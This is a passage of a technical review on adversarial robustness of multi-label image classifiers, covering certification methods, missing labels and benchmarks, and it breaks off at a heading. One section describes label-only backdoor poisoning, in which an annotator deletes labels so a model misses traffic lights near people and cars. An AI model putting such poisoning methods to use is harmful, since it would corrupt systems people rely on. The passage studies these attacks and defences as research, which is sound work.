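|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |

The zeros are a result of sampling. Even if all the noisy copies agree, a finite number of them cannot prove that $p$ is 100%. With 100,000 copies, for example, they prove with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when the noise is 0.5. (The summary table by Cohen and colleagues credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to a noise level of 0.5, which is probably a slip for 1.0.)

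### How MultiGuard counts surviving labels

In MultiGuard, the base classifier selects its $k'$ highest-ranked labels for each noisy copy of the input. A label's probability is the chance that it is selected for a random copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the $k$ labels with the highest probabilities. MultiGuard counts how often each label is selected and uses the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard confidence interval for proportions, to turn the counts into lower bounds for the true labels and upper bounds for the false ones. It divides the permitted 0.1% chance of error equally among the labels, so that all the bounds hold together with 99.9% confidence.

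The guarantee is a minimum overlap between the true labels $Y$ and the predicted labels $g_k$:

$$\min_{\|r\|_2 \le R} \big|\,Y \cap g_k(x+r)\,\big| \ \ge\ e .$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an image has $d$ true labels and an attack leaves fewer than $e$ of them in the top $k$. Then at least $d-e+1$ true labels are missing from the top $k$, and at least $k-e+1$ false labels are in it. Each of those false labels must have at least as many votes as each of the missing true ones. If the bounds on the votes rule this out, no such attack exists.

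A simpler method is to apply the multiclass certificate for top-$k$ predictions that Jia and colleagues published in 2020 to each true label, and count how many labels it certifies. This count is too pessimistic for two reasons. It lets the attacker use a different perturbation against each label, although a real attack must use the same altered image against all of them. It also treats the other true labels as competing for a place in the top $k$.

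MultiGuard bounds the votes of whole groups of labels instead. If each copy has one vote and a group of $u$ true labels has a combined share $P_u$, the group keeps at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(P_u)-R/s)$, and its strongest member keeps at least $1/u$ of that. The same reasoning limits how far a group of $v$ false labels with a combined share $Q_v$ can rise. MultiGuard certifies an overlap of $e$ if

$$\max_{u \le d-e+1} \frac{1}{u}\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P_u) - R/s\big) \;>\; \min_{v \le k-e+1} \frac{1}{v}\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(Q_v) + R/s\big).$$

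Here $P_u$ is the sum of the $u$ largest shares among the $d-e+1$ weakest true labels, and $Q_v$ is the sum of the $v$ smallest shares among the $k-e+1$ strongest false labels.

Suppose "person" and "dog" are the true labels and get 40% of the votes each, while three false labels get 8%, 7% and 5%. The classifier returns three labels, and the noise and the radius are both 0.5. An attack could cut either true label to 10.5%, which is too little to guarantee it a place among the three, so certifying the labels separately guarantees neither.

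However, the two true labels together can fall only from 80% to 43.7%, so one of them must have at least 21.9%. The three false labels together can rise only from 20% to 56.3%, so the lowest of them has at most 18.8%. At least one true label therefore stays in the top three, which gives a certified recall of 1/2 and a certified precision of 1/3. The proof does not identify which true label stays.

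This example assumes that the vote shares are known exactly. With 1,000 noisy copies and 20 possible labels, 400 votes for "dog" prove only that its share is at least about 34%, so the certificate fails. With 100,000 copies and the same proportions, the lower bound rises to about 39.4% and the certificate holds.

### What MultiGuard proves about photographs

MultiGuard's experiments use 500 random images from each of VOC 2007, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. The base classifiers were trained with the ASL loss on noisy images, and the added noise made the certificates substantially stronger. By default, the noise level is 0.5 and each image gets 1,000 noisy copies. On VOC, the base classifier predicts one label per copy and MultiGuard returns three labels per image. These numbers are three and ten on the other two datasets.

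For each image, certified precision is $e/k$ and certified recall is $e/d$. The table gives the averages in percent for VOC at a radius of 0.5.

| Method | Certified precision | Certified recall | Certified F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label separately (Jia and colleagues) | 24.3 | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| MultiGuard without group bounds | 23.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| MultiGuard | 31.3 | 66.4 | 42.6 |

Without group bounds, MultiGuard does slightly worse than the separate certificates, which already group the rival labels. When an image has only one true label and each copy has one vote, MultiGuard's certificate is identical to Jia and colleagues'. The 14.8-point gain in recall must therefore come from images with several labels. These make up at most 40% of VOC, so the average gain on them would be at least 37 points.

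Precision is low partly because the classifier makes more predictions than the average image has true labels. On VOC, with three predictions and an average of 1.4 true labels per image, precision cannot exceed about 47%. On MS-COCO, with ten predictions and an average of 2.9 true labels, the limit is 29%.

MultiGuard gives exact scores only for VOC at this radius and plots the rest as curves, which fall as the radius grows. On VOC the scores must reach zero by a radius of about 1.5, because 1,000 copies cannot prove a larger radius even when every vote goes to the same true label. More noise lowers the scores when there is no attack but makes them fall more slowly as the radius grows, as in multiclass work. Letting each copy vote for more labels has the opposite effect. Returning more labels raises certified recall but lowers precision on unaltered images.

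A radius of 0.5 is small. It lets an attacker change 1,000 pixel values by about four steps each on the 0–255 scale. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over an image 448 pixels square, each value can change by only a sixth of a step. The attack by Mahmood and Elhamifar, with its $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, can produce an $\ell_2$ change about 15 times as large, so MultiGuard's certificates at this radius do not cover it.

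MultiGuard's recall of 66.4% on VOC is not necessarily a better result than the multiclass ImageNet model's certified accuracy of 46% at the same noise level and radius, because ImageNet has 50 times as many labels and its model makes one prediction instead of three. The separate certificates by Jia and colleagues are a fairer comparison because they use the same images and the same number of predictions.

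### Other ways to use the shared input

Smoothing can certify the average of any bounded function, not only votes (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026). *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to protect a hidden 30-bit string that marks an image as AI-generated. It compares three methods: smoothing each bit separately, treating the bits as labels and applying MultiGuard's theorem, and smoothing the share of correct bits directly.

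With the direct method, if the radius equals the noise level, the guaranteed score is roughly the 16th percentile of the scores on the noisy copies. This method gave the lowest certified error rates, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to correlation between the bits. It is hard to apply to photographs, though, because a classifier doesn't have the true labels, whereas a watermark detector has the correct bits in advance.

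A certificate can also use the position of each object. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) study models that make many predictions from one input. They show that combining certificates gives no stronger guarantee if each consists only of a radius for its prediction. If "dog" is safe up to 0.3 and "bicycle" up to 0.4, every change of size 0.5 exceeds both limits. MultiGuard avoids this problem by also using the fact that labels share a fixed number of votes.

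Schuchardt and colleagues instead vary the noise across the image. For each prediction, they add little noise to the region that matters most and more elsewhere. An attacker who wants to change predictions in opposite corners then has to split the budget between them. The method improved both accuracy and certificates in image segmentation, which labels every pixel, and in classifying the nodes of a graph. Objects in a photograph also occupy different places, but the researchers did not test the method on multi-label image classifiers.

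### Covering a patch with masks

PatchDEMUX defends against an attacker who can change pixels in any way, but only inside one small region, such as a printed sticker in the scene. The region can be anywhere in the image and by default covers about 2% of it, or about 54 × 54 pixels in a 384 × 384 image.

The method splits the task into one yes-or-no question per label and applies an existing multiclass defence to each. The experiments use *PatchCleanser* (2021), which hides parts of the image behind masks. Its 36 overlapping masks form a grid and are large enough that at least one covers the whole adversarial patch, wherever it is.

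To decide whether a picture contains a dog, PatchCleanser classifies it 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it tests each mask that gave the minority answer by keeping that mask in place and classifying the picture again with each of the 36 masks added as a second one. If all the answers in one of these tests match the minority answer, PatchCleanser returns the minority answer. If no mask passes the test, it returns the majority answer.

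The certificate requires the classifier to be correct on the original image under every possible pair of masks. If it is, an attack cannot succeed. One mask hides the patch completely, so at least one of the first 36 predictions is correct. If the correct prediction is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch passes the second test. If it is in the majority, every mask that gave a wrong minority prediction fails that test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct prediction.

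PatchDEMUX repeats this check for every label and adds up the results. A present label that passes is a guaranteed true positive. A present label that fails counts as a possible false negative, and an absent label that fails counts as a possible false positive. This gives

$$\text{certified recall} = \frac{TP_{\min}}{TP_{\min}+FN_{\max}}, \qquad \text{certified precision} = \frac{TP_{\min}}{TP_{\min}+FP_{\max}} .$$

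Suppose a photograph has three true labels and PatchDEMUX certifies two of them. Then no patch of the permitted size can reduce recall below 2/3. If PatchDEMUX also fails to certify four absent labels as absent, precision cannot fall below 2/(2+4), or 1/3.

These bounds can be too pessimistic when there is only one patch. In PatchDEMUX's example, all three labels for a picture of a dog, a bicycle and people fail the check. But "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable to a patch in the bottom left corner, and "people" only to one near the top. The patch cannot be in both places, so at least one label is still predicted correctly, and the certified recall is 1/3 instead of zero.

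The location-aware version of the certificate records where each label is vulnerable and finds the position where the most labels are vulnerable at once. It does this separately for missed labels and false ones, then assumes that both worst cases happen together. Since the two cases may require different positions, the true bound can be higher.

### Results and running cost

The next table gives average precision in percent for the default patch size. The VOC model had no special training for masked images, while the MS-COCO models did.

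| Dataset and model | Undefended, no attack | Defended, no attack | Certified | Certified, location-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, ResNet | 87.6 | 81.0 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| MS-COCO, vision transformer | 91.1 | 85.3 | 41.8 | 44.9 |
| VOC 2007, vision transformer | 96.1 | 92.6 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

PatchDEMUX computes these scores by pooling the decisions for all labels and measuring the area under the precision–recall curve from 25% recall upwards, so they are not the mAP defined earlier.

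For the vision transformers, the defence lowers performance on unaltered images by 5.9 points on MS-COCO and 3.5 on VOC. The gap between ordinary and guaranteed performance is much larger. On MS-COCO at 50% certified recall, the location-aware certified precision is 56.0%, which allows for almost 0.8 false labels per guaranteed true one. At 75% recall it is 26.4%, or about 2.8 false labels per true one. Many MS-COCO objects are small, so two masks can easily hide an object completely.

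Larger patches need larger masks, which weakens the guarantee quickly. These results are for the MS-COCO vision transformer without special training for masked images.

| Patch size, share of image | Defended, no attack | Certified, location-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85.7 | 51.2 |
| 2% | 83.8 | 38.0 |
| 8% | 80.1 | 19.7 |
| 32% | 70.0 | 6.2 |

Fine-tuning on partly masked images raised the certified score for the 2% patch from 38.0% to the 44.9% in the earlier table.

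The defence is slow. When images are processed one at a time, the median time per image rises from 0.03 seconds without the defence to 5.7 seconds with 36 masks. This is far too slow for a self-driving car, one of the uses PatchDEMUX mentions. Using 16 masks instead takes 1.9 seconds and lowers the scores by at most two points.

Checking all 80 labels takes only about four times as long as checking one, because each run of the classifier gives an answer for every label. The extra time is needed because any one label can trigger a second round of masks. The median time equals that of about 180 runs of the undefended classifier. MultiGuard needs 1,000 runs, though a computer can process many of its noisy copies at once.

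*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* reports that PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a 2% patch. Its certified accuracy is therefore 74% of its clean accuracy, compared with 53% for PatchDEMUX on MS-COCO and 61% on VOC. The patch size and masking method are the same, but the models, images and metrics differ, so these ratios can't show how much of the gap comes from having several labels.

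### Attacks and errors outside both guarantees

Neither MultiGuard's certificate nor PatchDEMUX's can replace the other. Changing every colour value by half its range in a patch covering 2% of the image gives an $\ell_2$ change of about 47, nearly 100 times MultiGuard's radius of 0.5. None of PatchDEMUX's masks can fully cover a faint change spread over the whole image. An attacker who redraws the entire picture with an image generator can get past both certificates. PatchDEMUX's basic certificate extends to several patches if the underlying defence does, but its location-aware certificate assumes a single patch.

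The two also guarantee different things about the output. PatchDEMUX can guarantee that a particular label stays present or absent. MultiGuard guarantees only that a certain number of labels survive, not which ones, so the label that disappears could be "pedestrian". It also has to return $k$ labels, even when none apply to the image. The patch certificate in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) is weaker still, guaranteeing only that one true label stays in the top $k$.

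Smoothing each label separately, as Jiang and colleagues did with watermark bits, would avoid MultiGuard's need to predict a fixed number of labels. A label would count as present if the classifier predicted it for more than half the noisy copies of the input, and each decision would have its own certified radius. But this approach would lose the group bounds that produced MultiGuard's gains.

Deciding each label separately can also make the output semantically inconsistent, even without an attack. Suppose 30% of the noisy copies get the labels "car" and "vehicle", another 30% get "bus" and "vehicle", and the rest get none of the three. Each copy's labels are consistent, but a majority vote on each label returns "vehicle" without any type of vehicle. A certificate for each label would then protect an inconsistent output. Neither MultiGuard nor PatchDEMUX includes relations between labels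 in its proof.

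## What happens when training labels are missing?

Adversarial training and both certificates assume that the recorded labels are correct. Large multi-label datasets rarely guarantee this because someone would have to check every label on every image, which would take about 6.6 million yes-or-no decisions for the MS-COCO training set. If a dog is in a picture but not in its labels, adversarial training can teach a model to miss dogs more thoroughly than ordinary training does. The argument for this is mathematical, and the closest experiments involve multiclass models.

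### Two meanings of "partial labels"

Researchers use "partial labels" for two opposite problems. One is missing labels, where nobody has recorded whether some labels apply. Li and colleagues' survey of incomplete labels writes each entry as 1 (present), −1 (absent) or "?" (unknown). But many datasets do not mark the gaps, so −1 can also mean that nobody checked.

The other problem is candidate labels, where the recorded set contains all the true labels and some false ones. *Adversarial Partial Multi-Label Learning* (Yan and Guo, 2019) gives the example of pooling the answers of several crowd workers. The number of true labels among the candidates is unknown, whereas in the multiclass version exactly one candidate is true.

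In *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Burgert, Henkel and Demir (2026) call omitted labels subtractive noise and false ones additive noise. They cite their earlier finding that subtractive noise is especially harmful. As in the survey, "robust" here means robust to errors in the training labels.

The word "adversarial" can mislead in the same way. Yan and Guo train a generator to produce input features from labels, and a discriminator to distinguish those features from real data. The training is called adversarial because these two networks compete, and it doesn't involve attacks on the classifier.

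### How training methods fill the gaps

The simplest way to handle missing labels is to treat them all as absent. This turns some present labels into false negatives and adds to the absent labels, which already far outnumber the present ones. It also distorts the correlations between labels. "Cloud" and "sky" usually occur together, as Li and colleagues point out, but seem less related if annotators often record only one of them. A variant called WAN gives assumed absences less weight.

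Another approach is to leave missing labels out of the loss. This works only if the dataset marks some labels as absent. If it records only the labels that are present, a model can bring the loss close to zero by predicting every label for every image.

A third approach fills in missing labels with the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels. Burgert and colleagues use a cautious version that keeps a recorded label when the model's prediction matches it, ignores the label when the prediction is uncertain, and reverses it when the model confidently predicts the opposite.

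The extreme case is single-positive learning, in which each training image has one label known to be present and the rest are unknown. ImageNet is a natural example because its pictures often show several objects but have only one label. The ROLE method estimates the missing labels while controlling how many labels the model predicts per image. Li and colleagues cite a proof that single positives can be enough in theory, but report that results fall well short in practice, especially when images have many true labels.

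### How adversarial training can make a gap worse

Suppose a picture shows a dog but the training data marks "dog" as absent. The loss on that label is $\log(1+e^{f})$, where $f$ is the model's score for "dog". In adversarial training, the inner attack alters the image to increase this loss, which raises $f$ and strengthens the evidence for a dog. The outer step then trains the model to lower its score on the altered image, whereas ordinary training lowers it only on the original. If this succeeds where the evidence is strongest, the model will not predict "dog" for any change within the attack budget.

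In the photograph of a child throwing a ball for a dog, the scores for "person", "dog" and "ball" are 2, 1 and −1. All three are present, but the annotator marked only "person", and training treats the others as absent. The table shows the weight $p_c - y_c$ that each label's gradient receives in the attack. The attack lowers a label's score when its weight is negative.

| Label | Score | Weight if all three are marked | Weight if only "person" is marked |
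|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Dog | 1 | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Ball | −1 | −0.73 | 0.27 |

With only one label marked, 89% of the total weight goes into making the dog and the ball easier to recognise. Suppose the budget lets the attack move each score by 1.5. The attack raises the score for "dog" to 2.5, and the model then has to learn that this picture contains no dog. To keep answering "no dog" under any attack within the budget, the model must score the original photograph below −1.5, whereas ordinary training only requires a score below 0. The model would then miss the dog in the original photograph, so an attacker who wants to hide the dog would not need to change anything.

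The label that the annotator did mark also gets less protection, because all labels share one perturbation. If brightening a pixel raises the scores for "person" and "dog" equally, the combined weight is −0.12 + 0.73 = 0.61, so the attack brightens the pixel. This makes the person easier to recognise, which means the model isn't trained to resist attacks on that label.

A model also sees other pictures of dogs, some of them correctly marked. Suppose annotators mark one of three objects at random, so that a third of similar dogs have the label. Ordinary training would settle on a probability of 33%. If an attack can always move the score by $m$, adversarial training settles where the two pressures balance:

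$$\tfrac13\,\sigma(m-f) = \tfrac23\,\sigma(m+f).$$

For $m = 1.5$, the solution is $f \approx -1.59$, which is a probability of 17%. A lower threshold might still recover the dog label at 33%, but at 17% the label is harder to separate from those that are truly absent.

The effect reverses when annotators mark most of the dogs. If they mark 60%, the same calculation gives 74% instead of 60%. In this simple model, adversarial training exaggerates whichever answer is more common in the data, so it does the most harm to labels that annotators usually leave out. Li and colleagues note that these tend to be difficult labels, such as rare diseases in medical images. The calculation keeps $m$ fixed, but real training also changes how far an attack can move a score.

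Leaving unknown labels out of the loss avoids this suppression, but the model then gets no direct training to resist attacks on those labels. Accurate pseudo-labels could solve both problems if they come from the unaltered image. On an attacked image, the attack raises the scores of labels marked absent whether or not the object is there, so a rule that changes these labels to present when the model is confident could add false labels.

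False candidate labels have the opposite effect. If an image is wrongly labeled "cat", the attack makes it look less like a cat, and training then teaches the model to predict "cat" anyway.

### The closest experiments

*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) studied multiclass models that learn only from labels that each rule out one class, such as "not a cat". The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR10, where guessing would score 10%.

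| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with true labels | 78.1 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial training directly on complementary labels, seven losses | 11.0–15.4 | 10.3–12.9 |
| Predict the true labels first, then train adversarially | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Gradually stronger attacks and pseudo-labels | 65.9 | 40.3 |

Direct training failed partly because the attack needs the true label to directly lower the probability of the correct class. Given only "not a cat", it lowers the combined probability of the other nine classes, which may not affect the correct one much. The paper compares the result to a random attack. The gradients for different images also pointed in very different directions, and those reaching the network's first layer almost vanished early in training. Some of the direct methods did work on MNIST, the easiest of the four datasets.

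The last method in the table starts with a perturbation budget of zero and raises it over many epochs (passes through the training data). Over the same period, the attack shifts from all nine candidates to the most likely class, based on a running average of the model's predictions on unaltered images.

The two-step method is the easier one to try on multi-label data. A researcher could train an ordinary model, use it to fill in missing labels, and then begin adversarial training. This may work less well than it does on multiclass data, because any number of a photograph's unmarked labels may apply. In the multiclass case, exactly one of the nine candidate labels is true, so the model can pick the likeliest.

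Adversarial training was more successful in a multiclass test with candidate labels. *Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values* (Fuchs and Kalinke, 2025) compared methods on six real datasets, using PGD attacks with a budget of 0.1 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The attacks cut the accuracy of PRODEN, a standard method that keeps updating its estimate of the true label, from 64.1% to 28.9%. Under attack, five PRODEN models voting together reached 42.8%, and five trained on adversarial examples reached 48.7%.

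Fuchs and Kalinke's own ensemble reached 51.0% without adversarial training. It assigns each class an amount of evidence, much as UCAT does, and spreads the probability of ruled-out classes evenly over the candidates. But the standard deviations were 7 to 10 points, and the only attack tested was ten-step PGD.

*The Demon is in Ambiguity* contains the most direct use of adversarial training on multi-label data with missing labels. Each training image is labeled with one of 504 verbs, although several may fit. The attack treats the labeled verb as present and all others as absent, which creates the conditions for the suppression described above. Yet PGD training raised mAP on unaltered images from 55.1% to 56.6%, or from 55.9% to 57.0% when the model also used a graph of related verbs.

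That result is encouraging but does not rule out suppression, because mAP would not change if training lowered a verb's score equally on every image. The paper also reports no results under attack.

### Removing labels on purpose

Training labels can also be missing because an attacker deleted them. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) simulate such an attack in *Revising the Problem of Partial Labels from the Perspective of CNNs' Robustness*. It is a poisoning attack, meaning that it corrupts the training data and does not change the inputs the model receives after training.

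Their random attack deletes a given share of all label entries, whether present or absent. They describe the targeted attack in two incompatible ways. According to the introduction, it deletes some present labels and keeps all the absent ones, but according to the method section, the diagram and the table captions, it also deletes every absent label.

MS-COCO images have about three present labels out of 80, so removing 40% of the present labels deletes 1.5% of all entries under the first description and 98% under the second. The first would also be trivial to repair, because every blank would be a present label.

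To cope with the gaps, Zhang and colleagues add two terms to the usual loss on known labels:

$$L = L_{\text{known}} + e^{\,n-N} L_{\text{pseudo}} + P.$$

Here $n$ is the current epoch and $N = 10$ is the total number of epochs. Each pseudo-label starts at 1 and then becomes a weighted average of the model's predictions from the last three epochs. The pseudo-labels have a weight of 0.0001 in the first epoch, 0.37 in the ninth and 1 in the last. The penalty $P$ discourages the model from marking everything absent.

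If the attack has deleted all labels that mark a class as absent, every loss term initially favours predicting classes as present. The paper does not explain how the model then learns to predict that a class is absent.

The next table gives the mAP on MS-COCO, in percent. "One label" means that the attack left a single present label per image.

| Method | One label | Targeted, 60% removed | Targeted, 20% removed | Random, 60% removed | Random, 20% removed |
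|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing treated as absent | 63.9 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| WAN | 64.8 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 64.3 |
| ROLE | 65.9 | 73.1 | 77.1 | 61.1 | 65.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 67.1 | 74.0 | 77.4 | 61.6 | 66.0 |

The new method had the highest mAP in all 21 tests on MS-COCO, VOC and NUS-WIDE, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. But in the first row, the scores for removing 20% of present labels and removing 20% of all labels differ by 5.5 points. They should be nearly the same, because when training treats missing labels as absent, both removals leave about 80% of the present labels marked and everything else absent. Rounding may explain part of the difference if the removal that targeted present labels always left at least one per image.

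Zhang and colleagues also argue that improving accuracy does not necessarily improve robustness. They measure robustness with D-Score (higher is better), which compares how a model distributes its attention with how features are distributed in the dataset. The table shows results after targeted removal of 40% of present labels.

| Method | MS-COCO mAP | MS-COCO D-Score | VOC mAP | VOC D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
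| Missing treated as absent | 67.0 | 0.368 | 87.3 | 0.528 |
| WAN | 70.8 | 0.361 | 87.9 | 0.525 |
| ROLE | 75.4 | 0.512 | 90.0 | 0.568 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 75.8 | 0.537 | 90.3 | 0.615 |

The claim rests on one method, WAN, which had a higher mAP than the simplest method but a slightly lower D-Score. The drops of 0.007 and 0.003 are tiny, and the paper reports no repeated runs. For the other methods, accuracy and D-Score rose together. D-Score also doesn't use adversarial examples, so even a large difference would not show which model better resists altered inputs.

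### Backdoors planted through labels alone

An attacker who carefully chooses which labels to remove can plant a backdoor as well as lower accuracy. A backdoor is a hidden fault that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest annotation company that can change labels but not images. The company uses an ordinary combination of objects as the trigger, such as a person, a car and a traffic light.

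In one version of the attack, the attacker finds every training image that contains a person, a car and a traffic light, and deletes "traffic light" from its labels. The trained model then tends to miss traffic lights when people and cars are also present. Other versions add a false label or replace one label with another.

The deletion attack altered 1.5% of training images on MS-COCO and 5% on VOC, where it removed the label "car" from images that also showed a person. The table gives the percentage of trigger images on which the model missed the target. For the backdoored models, Chen and colleagues counted only images that the clean model had labelled correctly.

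| Dataset and model | Clean model misses | Backdoored model misses | mAP, clean | mAP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, ML-Decoder | 9.4 | 88.1 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| VOC 2007, ML-GCN | 23.6 | 93.8 | 90.8 | 89.9 |
| MS-COCO, ML-Decoder | 9.6 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| MS-COCO, ML-GCN | 36.6 | 96.1 | 82.6 | 82.3 |

Shorter triggers worked better because images containing only part of a long trigger keep their correct labels and train the model to recognise the target. Chen and colleagues suggest that ML-GCN was more vulnerable because people and cars often appear together without a traffic light, so its label graph makes the false output plausible. A consistency check would probably miss the attack for the same reason.

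The deleted labels also look like ordinary omissions. Annotators who regularly skip traffic lights in crowded street scenes could accidentally create a similar fault, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Retraining the output layers of an ML-Decoder model on 5,000 clean images still left a backdoor attack with a 65% success rate. Transforming the input images reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 38%, but also cut mAP from 90% to 70%. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes a defence based on differences in how the model's weights converge during training.

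*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that the attacker cannot add the trigger to an arbitrary picture, because the objects have to be in the scene. Label-only backdoors developed after this attack, such as the one in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), do not depend on multi-label data.

The attack is also easier to notice in the attacked class's average precision than in the overall mAP. In the 2026 conference paper *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on VOC 2007 and measured an overall mAP of 91.8%, but an average precision of only 74.8% for the attacked class. Their own attack, which uses an image generator to add a subtle trigger, kept that class at 93.5% but succeeded on only 67.5% of images, compared with 87.5% for the older attack. Checking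 each label's average precision on a trusted test set could therefore expose the older attack but not the newer one.

### When the test labels have gaps too

Missing test labels can make a successful attack look harmless or even helpful. Suppose a model correctly finds the person, dog and ball in an image, but the test data marks only "person". If the evaluation treats unmarked objects as absent, it counts "dog" and "ball" as errors. An attack that makes the model miss both would then appear to improve its accuracy.

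| Model's output | True errors | Recorded errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three labels, before the attack | 0 | 2 |
| "Person" only, after an attack hides the dog and ball | 2 | 0 |
| No labels, after an attack hides everything | 3 | 1 |

When scored against the recorded labels, both attacks appear to improve the classifier. An untargeted attack that uses those labels would also work in the wrong direction, because it would push the classifier to keep "dog" and "ball" in its output. The measured damage could then be much smaller than the damage possible for an attacker who looked at the picture.

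Comparing a model's outputs before and after an attack does not require complete labels. It measures how much the attack changed, but not whether each change created an error or corrected one. Song and colleagues attacked only images that the model labeled perfectly, but this does not solve the problem either. When test labels are incomplete, that filter discards images where the model correctly found an object missing from the labels.

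Many correct labels can be missing. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* expanded the labels of 25,200 test images from one verb each to about 119,000 in total. A model that predicted exactly the new labels would have a precision of only 21% when scored against the old ones. Even the new labels may be incomplete, because annotators chose from 100 suggested verbs per image instead of all 504. However, in a check on 500 fully annotated images, such suggestions covered 98% of the verbs people had chosen.

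Missing labels also affect robustness certificates. If a ball in the picture is unlabelled but the model recognises it under every pair of masks, PatchDEMUX counts a possible false positive, which lowers the certified precision even though the model is right. The proof is still valid for the recorded labels.

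## Why is there no standard benchmark for multi-label robustness?

Multi-label defences are hard to compare partly because test labels are incomplete. Researchers also use different attack goals, budgets and scores, so results from different papers are rarely comparable. Multiclass researchers solved much of this problem with a shared leaderboard. A multi-label leaderboard would be harder to design because a classifier can mislabel a single image in many ways, and there have been few defences to rank.

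### What multiclass researchers share

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) fixes the datasets, norms and perturbation budgets, and ranks models by robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so the leaderboard uses attacks to find an upper bound, which a stronger attack can only lower.

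The attacks come from AutoAttack, an ensemble of four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on the margin between scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier ones. None needs tuning, so researchers can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

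RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features can make an attack fail without making the model more robust. Even so, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One model's developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5% and Square Attack with 30 random restarts lowered to 7.4%. Square Attack had already beaten the gradient attacks by more than ten points on this model, which is a sign of misleading gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack beats the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points.

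The next table gives the best scores from the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. The last column gives the number of defended models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted on the leaderboard.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 98 |
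| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 38 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 30 |

The newest entries date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same leaders for the three $\ell_\infty$ rankings. Reported scores can differ even with a shared leaderboard. Bunzel reports 75.28% on CIFAR-10 for a model called MeanSparse, which would put it first, while RobustBench's own table lists it second, with 73.10%.

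None of these rankings covers multi-label models, and the software accepts only the three datasets in the table. Croce and colleagues suggest extending the approach to image segmentation, image retrieval, language and malware detection, but don't mention multi-label classification. They plan to add datasets and types of attack only once these become "widely accepted". Multi-label researchers have no widely accepted budget, partly because they have no leaderboard to help standardize one.

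A single search in late 2026 found no benchmark for multi-label robustness, though it could have missed one. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) covers multiple attacks rather than multiple labels. It tested 16 defended multiclass models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, and in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing.

### The closest multi-label studies

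The closest things to a standard benchmark are comparisons of attacks from Wenjian Luo's group. In *Comprehensive comparisons of gradient-based multi-label adversarial attacks* (2024), Chen, Luo and colleagues adapted four multiclass attacks, including PGD and MI-FGSM. That study covers only gradient-based attacks, but a later one by Chen and colleagues covers black-box attacks. Liu and colleagues compared nine attacks, including the four adapted ones, but tested no defended models.

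Liu and colleagues let ML-CW run for up to 250 times as many steps as PGD or MI-FGSM, which may explain some of its lead.

Multiclass researchers have had the same problem. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that new attacks tend to beat older ones in experiments that differ in their settings and in the number of calls to the model. When they compared more than 100 implementations under common conditions, only a few outperformed the rest, and many had bugs that weakened them or stopped them from running.

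The choice of images also limits what Liu and colleagues' results show. They attacked only images that the model labelled perfectly, which favoured simple scenes and meant that each model was tested on a different set of images. RobustBench avoids this by scoring every model on the same images and counting an error on an unaltered image as a failure.

Even the datasets are not fixed. Liu and colleagues could obtain only 169,823 of the 269,648 images in NUS-WIDE, because the rest were no longer accessible. NUS-WIDE and VOC 2012 had no separate test set, so they drew one for each at random from the training and validation images, and another team doing the same would get different test sets.

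### Why one score is not enough

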